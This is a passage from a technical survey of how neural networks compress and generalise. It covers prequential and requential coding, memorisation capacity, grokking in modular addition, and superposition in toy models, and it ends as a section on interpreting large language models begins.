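The example with the seed suggests coding the training run instead of its result. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender codes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that batch in exactly the same way, which leaves them with identical networks again, and they continue with the next batch. The total length is

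Σ −log₂ pₜ(xₜ),

where pₜ(xₜ) is the probability that the network gives to batch t before training on it. This sum is the area under the training loss curve, measured in bits. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted a single weight.

Suppose the loss on four batches of 1,000 tokens is 8, 5, 4 and 4 bits per token. The message is then 21,000 bits long. If the final network can code all four batches at 4 bits per token, the data account for 16,000 bits, and the other 5,000 are a rough estimate of how much the network has learned. On a graph, those 5,000 bits are the area between the loss curve and its final level. Nobody could rebuild the network from them alone, so they are not a code for it.

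The full prequential code lets the receiver rebuild the network, but it also encodes every unpredictable detail of the data. In the example, another thousand batches at 4 bits per token would add 4 million bits even if the network learned nothing from them. When Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights.

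Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, applied the subtraction to Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved checkpoints. For each model size they used a checkpoint with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The estimated information grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Growth is slower than proportional because of the shape of the loss curve. If the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as D^(−β), where D is the number of tokens so far, the area between the curve and the final loss grows as D^(1−β). The estimates were higher than the size of the same models at 4 bits per parameter, but the two trends would cross at around 20 billion parameters.

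### Recording only the choices

A receiver who only wants the network doesn't need the exact training data. Other data would do, provided that training on them gives a similar network. Qiu and colleagues build on this in requential coding, which uses two networks. The code describes the student. The teacher is usually a network of the same design that trains on real data. The sender and receiver share the student's starting weights, the training rule and the seed of a random number generator. Each step then goes as follows:

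1. A program draws candidate batches of data from the student's own predictions and numbers them. Because of the shared seed, the receiver can produce the same numbered list.
2. The sender, who also has the teacher, picks one candidate. The selection rule ensures that the picks follow the teacher's probabilities, as if the teacher had generated them.
3. The sender records the number of the chosen candidate and nothing else.
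4. Both sides train their copies of the student on the chosen batch.

The receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data.

The simplest selection rule is rejection sampling. Suppose a batch consists of one symbol, A or B. The student assigns each a probability of 1/2, while the teacher assigns A a probability of 3/4. The sender goes down the list and stops at the first candidate it accepts, accepting every A but each B only with probability 1/3. Each candidate it considers has a 1/2 chance of being an accepted A and a 1/6 chance of being an accepted B, so the chosen symbol is A with probability 3/4, which matches the teacher.

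More efficient rules need about as many bits per symbol as the KL divergence of the teacher from the student, which is 0.19 bits here. Coding a particular symbol with the student's predictions would take one bit. If the two networks agreed completely, the divergence would be zero and the first candidate would always be enough. Each message also has a small overhead, so it is more efficient to code symbols in large batches. A million such symbols coded together take about 189,000 bits plus an overhead of around 40. Over a whole run, the code length is roughly the area between the student's loss curve and the teacher's.

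Requential coding is not yet a practical way to store a network, because the sender would have to search through about 2^KL candidates at each step, which is too many for a real batch. Instead of producing the compressed file, Qiu and colleagues prove how long it would be, and measure that length by training the student on batches drawn directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training.

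The choice of teacher affects the code's length, since every disagreement between teacher and student adds bits. Qiu and colleagues smooth the teacher by averaging its weights over recent steps. They also periodically reset it to the student's weights and train it on real data until its loss returns to its earlier level, which usually leaves it closer to the student. They expect better teachers to shorten the code substantially.

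The code describes the student exactly, but the student only approximates a network trained directly on the data. The code's length can also overstate how much information the student contains at the end of training. The code can only get longer as training continues, so its length still includes anything the student learned early and later forgot.

### Larger models with shorter codes

In experiments on text and images, Qiu and colleagues found that requential coding needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per training token as prequential coding. For language models with 20 training tokens per parameter, it used about one bit per parameter, or a twentieth of a bit per token. As the models got larger, the total code length grew more slowly than the parameter count.

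They also compared models of different sizes at the same loss. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and measured the code length when each one reached the final loss of the smallest. Larger models had shorter codes. A larger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so there is less of the training run to record, and the code length doesn't directly depend on the number of weights. Ensembles that averaged the predictions of up to eight networks also needed a shorter code than a single network to reach the same loss, even though the largest ensemble had eight times as many parameters.

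Part of this advantage comes from extra computation. To decode a large model, the receiver has to train a large model, which takes more work but allows a shorter message. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small models might also compress further if a larger model were used to help encode their training data.

### From a short code to a guarantee

A short code limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. In the simplest case, the n training examples are independent and the error lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is then at most

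√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L is the code length in bits. The reason is the same as for Guess and Check: there are few candidates, here at most about 2^L models with codes that short. The code itself must not depend on the data.

With δ = 0.05, the gap for the 200-bit rule from the table is at most 27 percentage points after 1,000 examples and 2.7 points after 100,000. For the list of 1,000 labels, the limit is 59 points, which doesn't guarantee better accuracy than the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

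The tokens in a text are not independent, so Finzi and colleagues derived a version for language models. Let C be the code length divided by the number of training tokens, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Apart from a negligible term and any accuracy lost to rounding, the gap in loss is at most about

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of different tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their illustration, a model has 3 bits per parameter, 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats per token, while the training loss is around 2 and uniform guessing would give 11. The guarantee is real but loose. At one bit per parameter, the same formula gives about 0.7.

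Qiu and colleagues computed such bounds for the students in their experiments. At 20 tokens per parameter, the bounds were better than those from a 4-bit code, even assuming that rounding to 4 bits loses no accuracy. The bounds also tightened as the models grew. For text coded character by character, the gap was at most 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its code grew faster, and the bound was best after about one pass. This matches the gradual overfitting seen in practice, which cannot be detected by counting the final weights.

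The guarantee covers only the average loss on the next token if each token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same. Finzi and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how good the model's own writing is. The bounds also don't explain why training produces networks with short codes.

### What a network can store and what training puts there

One bit per parameter is well below what a network can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage capacity by training small GPT-style transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits. Like the random labels on CIFAR-10, the sequences had no pattern to learn, so any bits the trained network saved in encoding them had to come from memorization.

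As the number of training sequences grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used almost none of the extra precision for storage. These figures are lower limits on capacity because gradient descent may not find the parameter values that store the most.

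Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a similar method and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their small transformers had to memorise one random label for each short arithmetic expression, while those of Morris and colleagues had to memorise every token of a sequence, and the architectures differed too. Capacity evidently depends on the network, the training procedure and the kind of thing to be stored.

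A network with enough capacity to memorise its training data may still learn a general rule instead. Song and Ye trained their models on half of all divisions modulo a prime number. For the prime 113 this gives 6,328 examples, and random labels for them would carry about 43,000 bits, which should fit into some 55,000 parameters. But models somewhat larger than memorisation required still learned the general rule without memorising first. Only larger models reached perfect training accuracy well before they were accurate on new examples. Song and Ye's explanation is that memorising takes longer the more of its capacity a network has to fill, so small models learn the rule before they can memorise the data. In their fit, memorising took about 37 passes through the data when the labels filled a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they filled half.

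For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separated memory of particular passages from general knowledge of language by comparing each model with a reference model trained on much more text. Models memorised passages until they reached capacity. As the training set grew further, they stored less about individual passages, and their loss on new text fell. On large training sets without duplicates, the models completed passages from the training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so a correct completion was not evidence that a model had memorised the passage.

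The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, a typical average for English, this text would take up 60 terabytes. (Morris and colleagues put it at only about 7 terabytes, but that would be less than half a byte per token.) If the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, measured on models with at most 20 million parameters, also holds for this larger model, it could memorise only 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The training text would then be about 17,000 times as large as the model's capacity. With Song and Ye's capacity figure, the ratio would be about 76,000.

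Much of that text is predictable, so its size on disk overstates the information in it. If a good model needs 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token to encode the text, the ratio falls to about 1,500. However predictable the text is, the model can store on average at most one bit for every 520 tokens of training data. It may still hold some often-repeated passages word for word, but it can't hold most of the text, so it isn't a compressed copy from which someone could recover the training data. The rate of one bit per parameter doesn't apply to Llama 3, because it comes from models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 was trained on 1,875.

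### More data, more complex rules

In the two-part example, the shortest description switched from a simple rule to a complex one at 438 labels. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether trained networks switch in the same way. For a rule p and N examples, they write the expected total as a fixed cost plus a cost per example:

L(p) + N × (average bits per label under p).

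The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Besides the shape of the digit, each image contained two cues that Marty and colleagues could control. The digit's colour was easy to use but only partly reliable. A small watermark at the edge could be a very good predictor, but a network had to learn many arbitrary patterns to use it.

To estimate the fixed number of bits needed to describe how to use one cue, they scrambled the other cues, trained a network and measured the area between its prequential loss curve and its final loss. They then calculated the dataset size at which the shortest total description would switch from using one cue to using another. Finally, they trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and scrambled one cue at a time in the test images to see which cue each network relied on.

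With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. In a second set of tests, they switched from shape to the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all the variations. The first switch took less data when the colours were less reliable, and the second took more when there were more watermark patterns. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump because it covers only rules that use a single cue.

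More data therefore helped in the first case but could do harm in the second. A network that relies on the watermark does better on images like those in its training set but fails when the link between watermark and label changes. The guarantees in the previous subsections don't cover this failure because they assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. These results come from one artificial task whose cues are easy to separate, which is rarely true of real images.

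In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the two-part code to measure data instead of models. Among all programs that can model the data within a fixed computing time T, they take the one with the smallest expected total of program length plus the bits needed to code the data with the program's help. The program's length is the epiplexity of the data, or how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract. The expected number of bits for coding the data is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a learner.

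A random string has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, and an endlessly repeating pattern has little of either. The time limit matters, for example, for the output of a secure random number generator. A short program produces this output, but if the generator really is secure, no learner with realistic computing time can find a pattern in it, so it counts as random.

A limit on computing time can also make the structure a network learns larger than the program that generated its data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, producing recognisable shapes that move and collide. A learner with unlimited computing time could run the rules. One with less time does better by learning the shapes and how they behave, which takes a longer description.

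Researchers estimate epiplexity from the area between the loss curve and the final loss, or from the requential code. Qiu and colleagues compared datasets of 5 billion tokens each. Text had the most learnable structure and images had much less, even though the images had higher entropy. Random and repeating strings had very little. Epiplexity measures how much a network can learn from the data, but not whether what it learns is useful for a particular task.

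### Testing the link between compression and generalisation

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether networks with shorter codes generalise better. Its measure is the prequential regret, which is the length of the prequential code minus the number of bits the final network needs to encode the same training labels. In the toy example above, the regret is the 5,000 bits left after subtracting the data.

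Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training procedure often produces for the given inputs. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels well, but not to memorise them so thoroughly that they could almost be recovered from the weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network, so they ran experiments.

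They trained 540 image networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and other settings. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. The strongest earlier measure in their comparison reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. A direct estimate of the information in the weights reached only 0.25 and 0.08. Results for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100 were similarly strong, apart from three outliers with negative regret. These three had fitted less than a quarter of their training labels, so the theorem does not apply to them.

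This supports the link between weights with short descriptions and good generalisation, but less strongly than the correlations suggest. The prequential code measures the loss on each block of data before the network has trained on it. Subtracting the final training loss gives the regret, which is close to the average gap between performance on new and old data over the run. Some of its correlation with the final gap is therefore built in. The regret is still useful because it needs no separate test set, but it is not independent evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation. The experiments also cover only one family of image networks, and do not test transformers or language.

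The theoretical bounds guarantee that a network with a short code and a low training error will perform well on new data of the same kind, but a network without a known short code may generalise just as well. A small gap between training and test error does not by itself show that a network performs well, since a network that gives every image the same answer is equally bad on training images and new ones.

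### Short codes that training misses

The usual loss contains only the second part of the two-part code, so gradient descent does not directly minimise the total code length. Any preference for short descriptions of the network has to come from the architecture, the starting weights and the path of training.

These influences can leave training very far from the shortest solution. Shaw and colleagues studied transformers on the task of classifying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They built one transformer by hand, using a compiler that turns a written program into transformer weights. They also trained transformers from random starting weights, once with the ordinary loss and once with a loss that adds an estimate of the network's description length.

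| Starting weights | Loss | Bits for the network | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | With description length | about 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | With description length | about 870 | 100% | 100% |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but only the hand-built one also works on longer strings. Its code is about 3,000 times shorter than that of the network trained with the same loss, so it scores better on that loss, but gradient descent failed to reach it from a random start. Adding code length to the loss is therefore not enough to make training find a short code. This was a small test on a task known to be difficult for transformers, and it doesn't show how far a large language model is from its own shortest description.

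A short code need not be readable either. The 870-bit network is easy to explain because people wrote the program behind it. The requential code of a language model is a series of numbers, each identifying one batch of data in an extremely long list. Decoding it takes about as much computation as training the network and yields the same huge set of weights. None of the numbers corresponds to a fact the model can recall or to a step in its computation.

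## Small networks whose learned structure has been worked out

For a few small networks, researchers have traced how the weights turn an input into an answer. The most thoroughly studied one adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and returns the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. During training, it learned to place the numbers around circles and add them by rotation, although neither the training data nor the loss contains circles, sines or cosines.

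### A rule learned late

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 227,000 parameters on this task. The network represents each number with its own list of 128 adjustable values, called an embedding. These values start out random, so they don't initially encode that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

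The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did poorly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those other pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022, and researchers call it grokking.

The training rule included weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. A weight with zero gradient from the loss therefore halved about every 700 steps.

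### Addition by rotation

The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus. For addition modulo 5, the numbers 0 to 4 lie 72° apart on a circle, starting with 0 at 0°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. This is correct because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

The network stores coordinates instead of angles, and two identities from trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

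cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The coordinates are (−0.809, −0.588) for 3 and (0.309, −0.951) for 4. The first identity gives −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809, and the second gives −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588 (with rounding). These are the coordinates of the point at 144°.

The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the circle don't score much lower. On a second circle, consecutive numbers are 144° apart, so those neighbours score far lower there.

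| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the circle with 72° steps | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score on the circle with 144° steps | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With 113 numbers, a single circle would hardly work, because the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five circles, on which the angle between consecutive numbers is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 1/113 of a turn. These multiples are called frequencies. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.59.

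### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. A random list contains waves of every frequency, but the embeddings contained strong waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights that turn hidden units into scores were almost entirely a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency.

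These patterns could have been a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. When they replaced the 433 units with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, whereas removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing. Together these tests are strong evidence that the network works almost entirely by rotation.

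### Memorising, building and cleaning up

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they looked for them earlier in training. They calculated the loss with only those five frequencies left in the scores, to measure how well rotation works by itself. They also calculated the training loss with those frequencies removed, to measure how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

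| Passes through the data | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | The training loss fell, even without the five frequencies. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | The loss without the five frequencies rose, and the loss with only those frequencies began to fall. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Clean-up | The weights shrank sharply and the test loss dropped. |

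The network therefore built its solution gradually over thousands of passes before it suddenly improved on new pairs. Until the clean-up, the remains of the memorised solution still spoiled its answers to those pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, since rotation fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation does. With less weight decay the network took much longer to generalise, and without any form of regularisation it never did. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared. They could not predict when the jump would come, and their two measures require knowing in advance which frequencies the network will end up using.

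### Why a unit settles on one frequency

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from in a simpler network, with two layers and 512 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 23. At the start, each unit's random weights are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. The analysis assumes that the starting weights are small and that units square their input, in which case the frequencies within a unit grow independently of one another early in training. A frequency grows faster if it is already strong and if its waves in the incoming and outgoing weights are well aligned. As with the strong and weak patterns in matrix factorisation, a small initial advantage compounds until one frequency dominates the unit, so the random starting weights determine which frequency that is.

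The same analysis shows how a unit that only adds its inputs can help to multiply them. Suppose the incoming weights give the unit the sum

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ),

where ω is 2π/23 times the frequency and φ is an offset, or phase. Squaring a sum u + v produces the product 2uv, and here the square contains the wave cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ), which depends on a + b. In the trained network, the phase of the outgoing weights was indeed twice that of the incoming ones.

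That network used ReLU units instead of squares, but a ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the absolute value can serve the same purpose as the square. He and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with absolute values or squares, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with functions that change sign with their input, such as the cube.

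A single unit also produces unwanted waves that depend on its phase. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, these waves cancel when the network adds up all the units. The remaining error boosts the wrong answers equal to twice each input. For 3 + 4, these are 6 and 8, and each gets half the boost that 7 gets, so 7 still scores highest.

When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs from training and added weight decay, this network also grokked. After memorising the training pairs, it answered 8 + 3 correctly if it had seen 3 + 8, but failed on pairs it had seen in neither order. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each unit. Events followed broadly the same order as in the transformer, but the balance between weight decay and the loss differed. This network's weights kept growing while the test loss first fell, whereas the transformer's were already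 shrinking as its circuit formed.

### Rival procedures for the same task

A network can also add on a circle without adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the rotation method the Clock and describe a second method, the Pizza, which averages the two points. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 1 is at 30°. Their midpoint lies at an angle of 345°. Doubling this angle gives 690°, or 330° after a full turn, which is the position of 11.

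The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, so neither midpoint has a direction. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some pairs come close.

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In a transformer, a component called attention combines information from different positions in the input. Ordinary attention calculates how much weight to give each position, which provides a way to multiply. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and networks with fixed attention weights tended to learn the Pizza. In one network with fixed weights, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. One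 circle alone gave only 32.8% accuracy because it fails on pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on it. Different circles fail on different pairs, so three of them together gave 91.4%. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention between fixed and ordinary, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched.

Most of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs met a strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left analyzing these networks for later.

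Two papers from 2025 argue that the solutions have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that each number from 0 to 14 has a different pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, 14 is the only one with remainders 2 and 4. A network could therefore work out the two remainders of a sum separately and choose the only answer that matches both.

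A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version of the method. Each unit responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and together the units favour the one answer that belongs to all the relevant groups. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same method.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the plan needs few frequencies. For modulus 113, four chosen at random are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer scores higher than every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew with the modulus at about this logarithmic rate. They also replaced the units in many networks with fitted waves, usually without any loss of accuracy, though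 the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. They could not explain why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every possible frequency, while adding either embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not arise naturally. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and looked at the inputs to each group. In networks with ordinary attention and in those with fixed attention, these inputs formed almost the same flat disc, the shape that the Pizza's averaging produces. A network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock also had this disc. They found the same pattern across hundreds of trained networks. The clear exception was a design that passes the two embeddings on side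 by side instead of adding them. It produced a four-dimensional shape that becomes the disc when flattened.

These findings weaken the case that small changes in design lead to unrelated algorithms. However, part of the agreement comes from describing the networks more abstractly, since networks that follow the same plan can still use different frequencies and weights. The dispute also shows how difficult interpretation is, because researchers can inspect every weight and test every possible input, yet still disagree about how some of these networks combine the two numbers.

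### When and why grokking occurs

The circles do not depend on grokking, which is a delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. He and colleagues found the same waves when they trained on all the pairs, which left no new pairs to generalise to. Even a linear model can show grokking.

The earlier model had two weights and one training example, the input (1, 2) with target 5, and gradient descent moved its weights from (3, 0) to (3.4, 0.8). If the true weights are (1, 2), the correct output for a new input (1, 0) is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.1% per step, the model fits the training example almost exactly after ten steps but outputs about 3.4 for the new input. That output falls to 2.2 after 700 steps and 1.01 after 5,000. The training example changes the weights only along the direction (1, 2), so only weight decay can remove the error in the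 perpendicular direction, and it does so slowly. Doubling the weight decay would roughly halve the delay between fitting the training example and getting the new input right, and starting at (0, 0) would remove it.

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that this sequence occurs in linear regression with weight decay and more parameters than needed. They bound the delay in terms of the training settings, and their experiments suggest that the bounds also describe non-linear networks. They attribute grokking to particular training conditions rather than to an inherent defect of deep learning.

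Nanda and colleagues' transformer failed to generalise without regularisation, but some models can. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay. The delay before this model generalises depends on its starting weights, the strength of the true pattern and the number of examples relative to the number of inputs. Even when the model has nearly learned the useful pattern, what it has fitted to irrelevant inputs can keep its test accuracy down, especially near the threshold where it can only just fit its training data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also associates long delays with such thresholds.

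For larger networks, the leading explanation of grokking is still competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Varma and colleagues used this idea to predict two new effects and then observed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising when training continues on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement stops at partial accuracy. Liu and colleagues caused or prevented grokking by changing the size of the starting weights, and also found it outside algorithmic tasks.

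Song and Ye's small models learned modular division without memorising first, because how quickly a solution is learned matters as well as how efficient it is. A larger prime modulus means more examples, which take longer to memorise. Their fitted curves implied that above a prime of about 168, no model size would consistently memorise first. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay between memorising and generalising in all ten runs.

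### More features than neurons

The five circles of the modular-addition network take up only ten directions, far fewer than its 512 hidden units. A network that has to represent more features than it has units must use the same units for several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how this works in a small model.

Its input x consists of five numbers, the features. Each is usually zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to compress them into two numbers and then reconstruct all five:

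h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W assigns each feature a direction in the plane, Wᵀ measures how far h points in each of those directions, and b adds an adjustable constant for each feature. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. When each feature was active 5% of the time, the directions in the best solutions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, at full strength, and all the directions have length 1. Before the network adds b and applies the ReLU, each feature's reconstructed value is the cosine of the angle between its direction and feature 1's.

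| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Reconstruction before b and the ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

The ReLU turns the two negative values into zero. A negative b can remove the false readings of 0.31 by acting as a threshold. If the directions are 1.2 long and b is −0.45, feature 1 comes out as 1 and all the others as 0. But a feature at half strength would come out as only 0.28, so the trained models use a milder threshold, which leaves some interference.

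The method fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, the unadjusted reconstruction gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. Whether superposition helps therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active in 2.3% of inputs. Without superposition, the model could store two features perfectly but would have to ignore the other three, at least one of which is active in 14% of inputs. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active in 81% of inputs, and superposition would cause frequent errors.

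Elhage and colleagues saw this change when they gave the five features different importance and varied how often they were active. With features that were always active, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 20% it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 10% it stored all five. The ReLU is essential. For a linear model with equally important features, the loss behaves like

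Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. The first sum falls as the model stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear model, the overlap always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains. With a ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing while only one feature is active.

Gradient descent often missed the best arrangement in two dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Finding the best arrangement was much easier in three dimensions. Spaces with many dimensions also have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports similar models with 1,000 features, in which more frequent features tended to be better represented.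 Changing the weight decay changed how much the features overlapped.

### Why weights are hard to read

In the pentagon model, each of the two hidden values depends on several features. A value of 0.31 in the first could mean that feature 1 is weakly active or that feature 2 is fully active. Someone would need both values and the five directions to tell these cases apart. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition explains why many units in real networks respond to several unrelated things.

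The directions are partly arbitrary. Rotating the whole pentagon changes every non-zero entry of W but leaves WᵀW, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. A layer of ReLU units can't be rotated freely, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, but its units can be reordered without changing the output. The 512 hidden units of the modular-addition transformer have about 10¹¹⁶⁶ equivalent orders. Training from a different random start can also produce different frequencies. There are 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so two networks that add equally well may have hardly any weights in common.

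Gradient descent does not favour networks that are easier to understand, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. Weight decay acts on the weights directly, but it favours small weights whether or not they are easier to understand. In modular addition, it happened to remove what remained of the memorised solution.

Regular structure in a network can be hard to see until the weights are expressed in the right form. The embeddings for modular addition are a table of 14,464 numbers, and their regularity became obvious only after a Fourier transform, which suits this task because remainders repeat in cycles. Other tasks may need a different transformation, and the weights don't show which one.

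### What toy tasks cannot show

Addition modulo 113 has a known mathematical structure and only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers could compare the network with an exact formula and test it on every input. Neither is possible for a network that describes photographs or continues a text. The whole task also needed only one circuit. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models combine many larger circuits, and that analyzing even this small network took a lot of manual work.

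In the superposition model, Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, and those features also differ in frequency and often occur together. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks, and they suspect that shapes as neat as the pentagon are partly specific to the toy model.

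These cases also cannot show how common such clean structure is, because researchers chose the tasks for their clean answers. Even on modular addition, about two thirds of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer networks did not meet the criterion for circles. Those networks may follow rules that nobody has found yet, or they may have no short description.

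## How much of a large language model can be read

To find the features in a large language model, researchers usually train a second network on its activations. In 2025 researchers used this approach to produce partial, step-by-step accounts of how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into three tasks: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions.

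### Splitting activations into features

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for every token in its input. Each layer reads from these lists and adds its output to the numbers in them. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP layers, which are ordinary layers of hidden units (neurons) that process each token separately.

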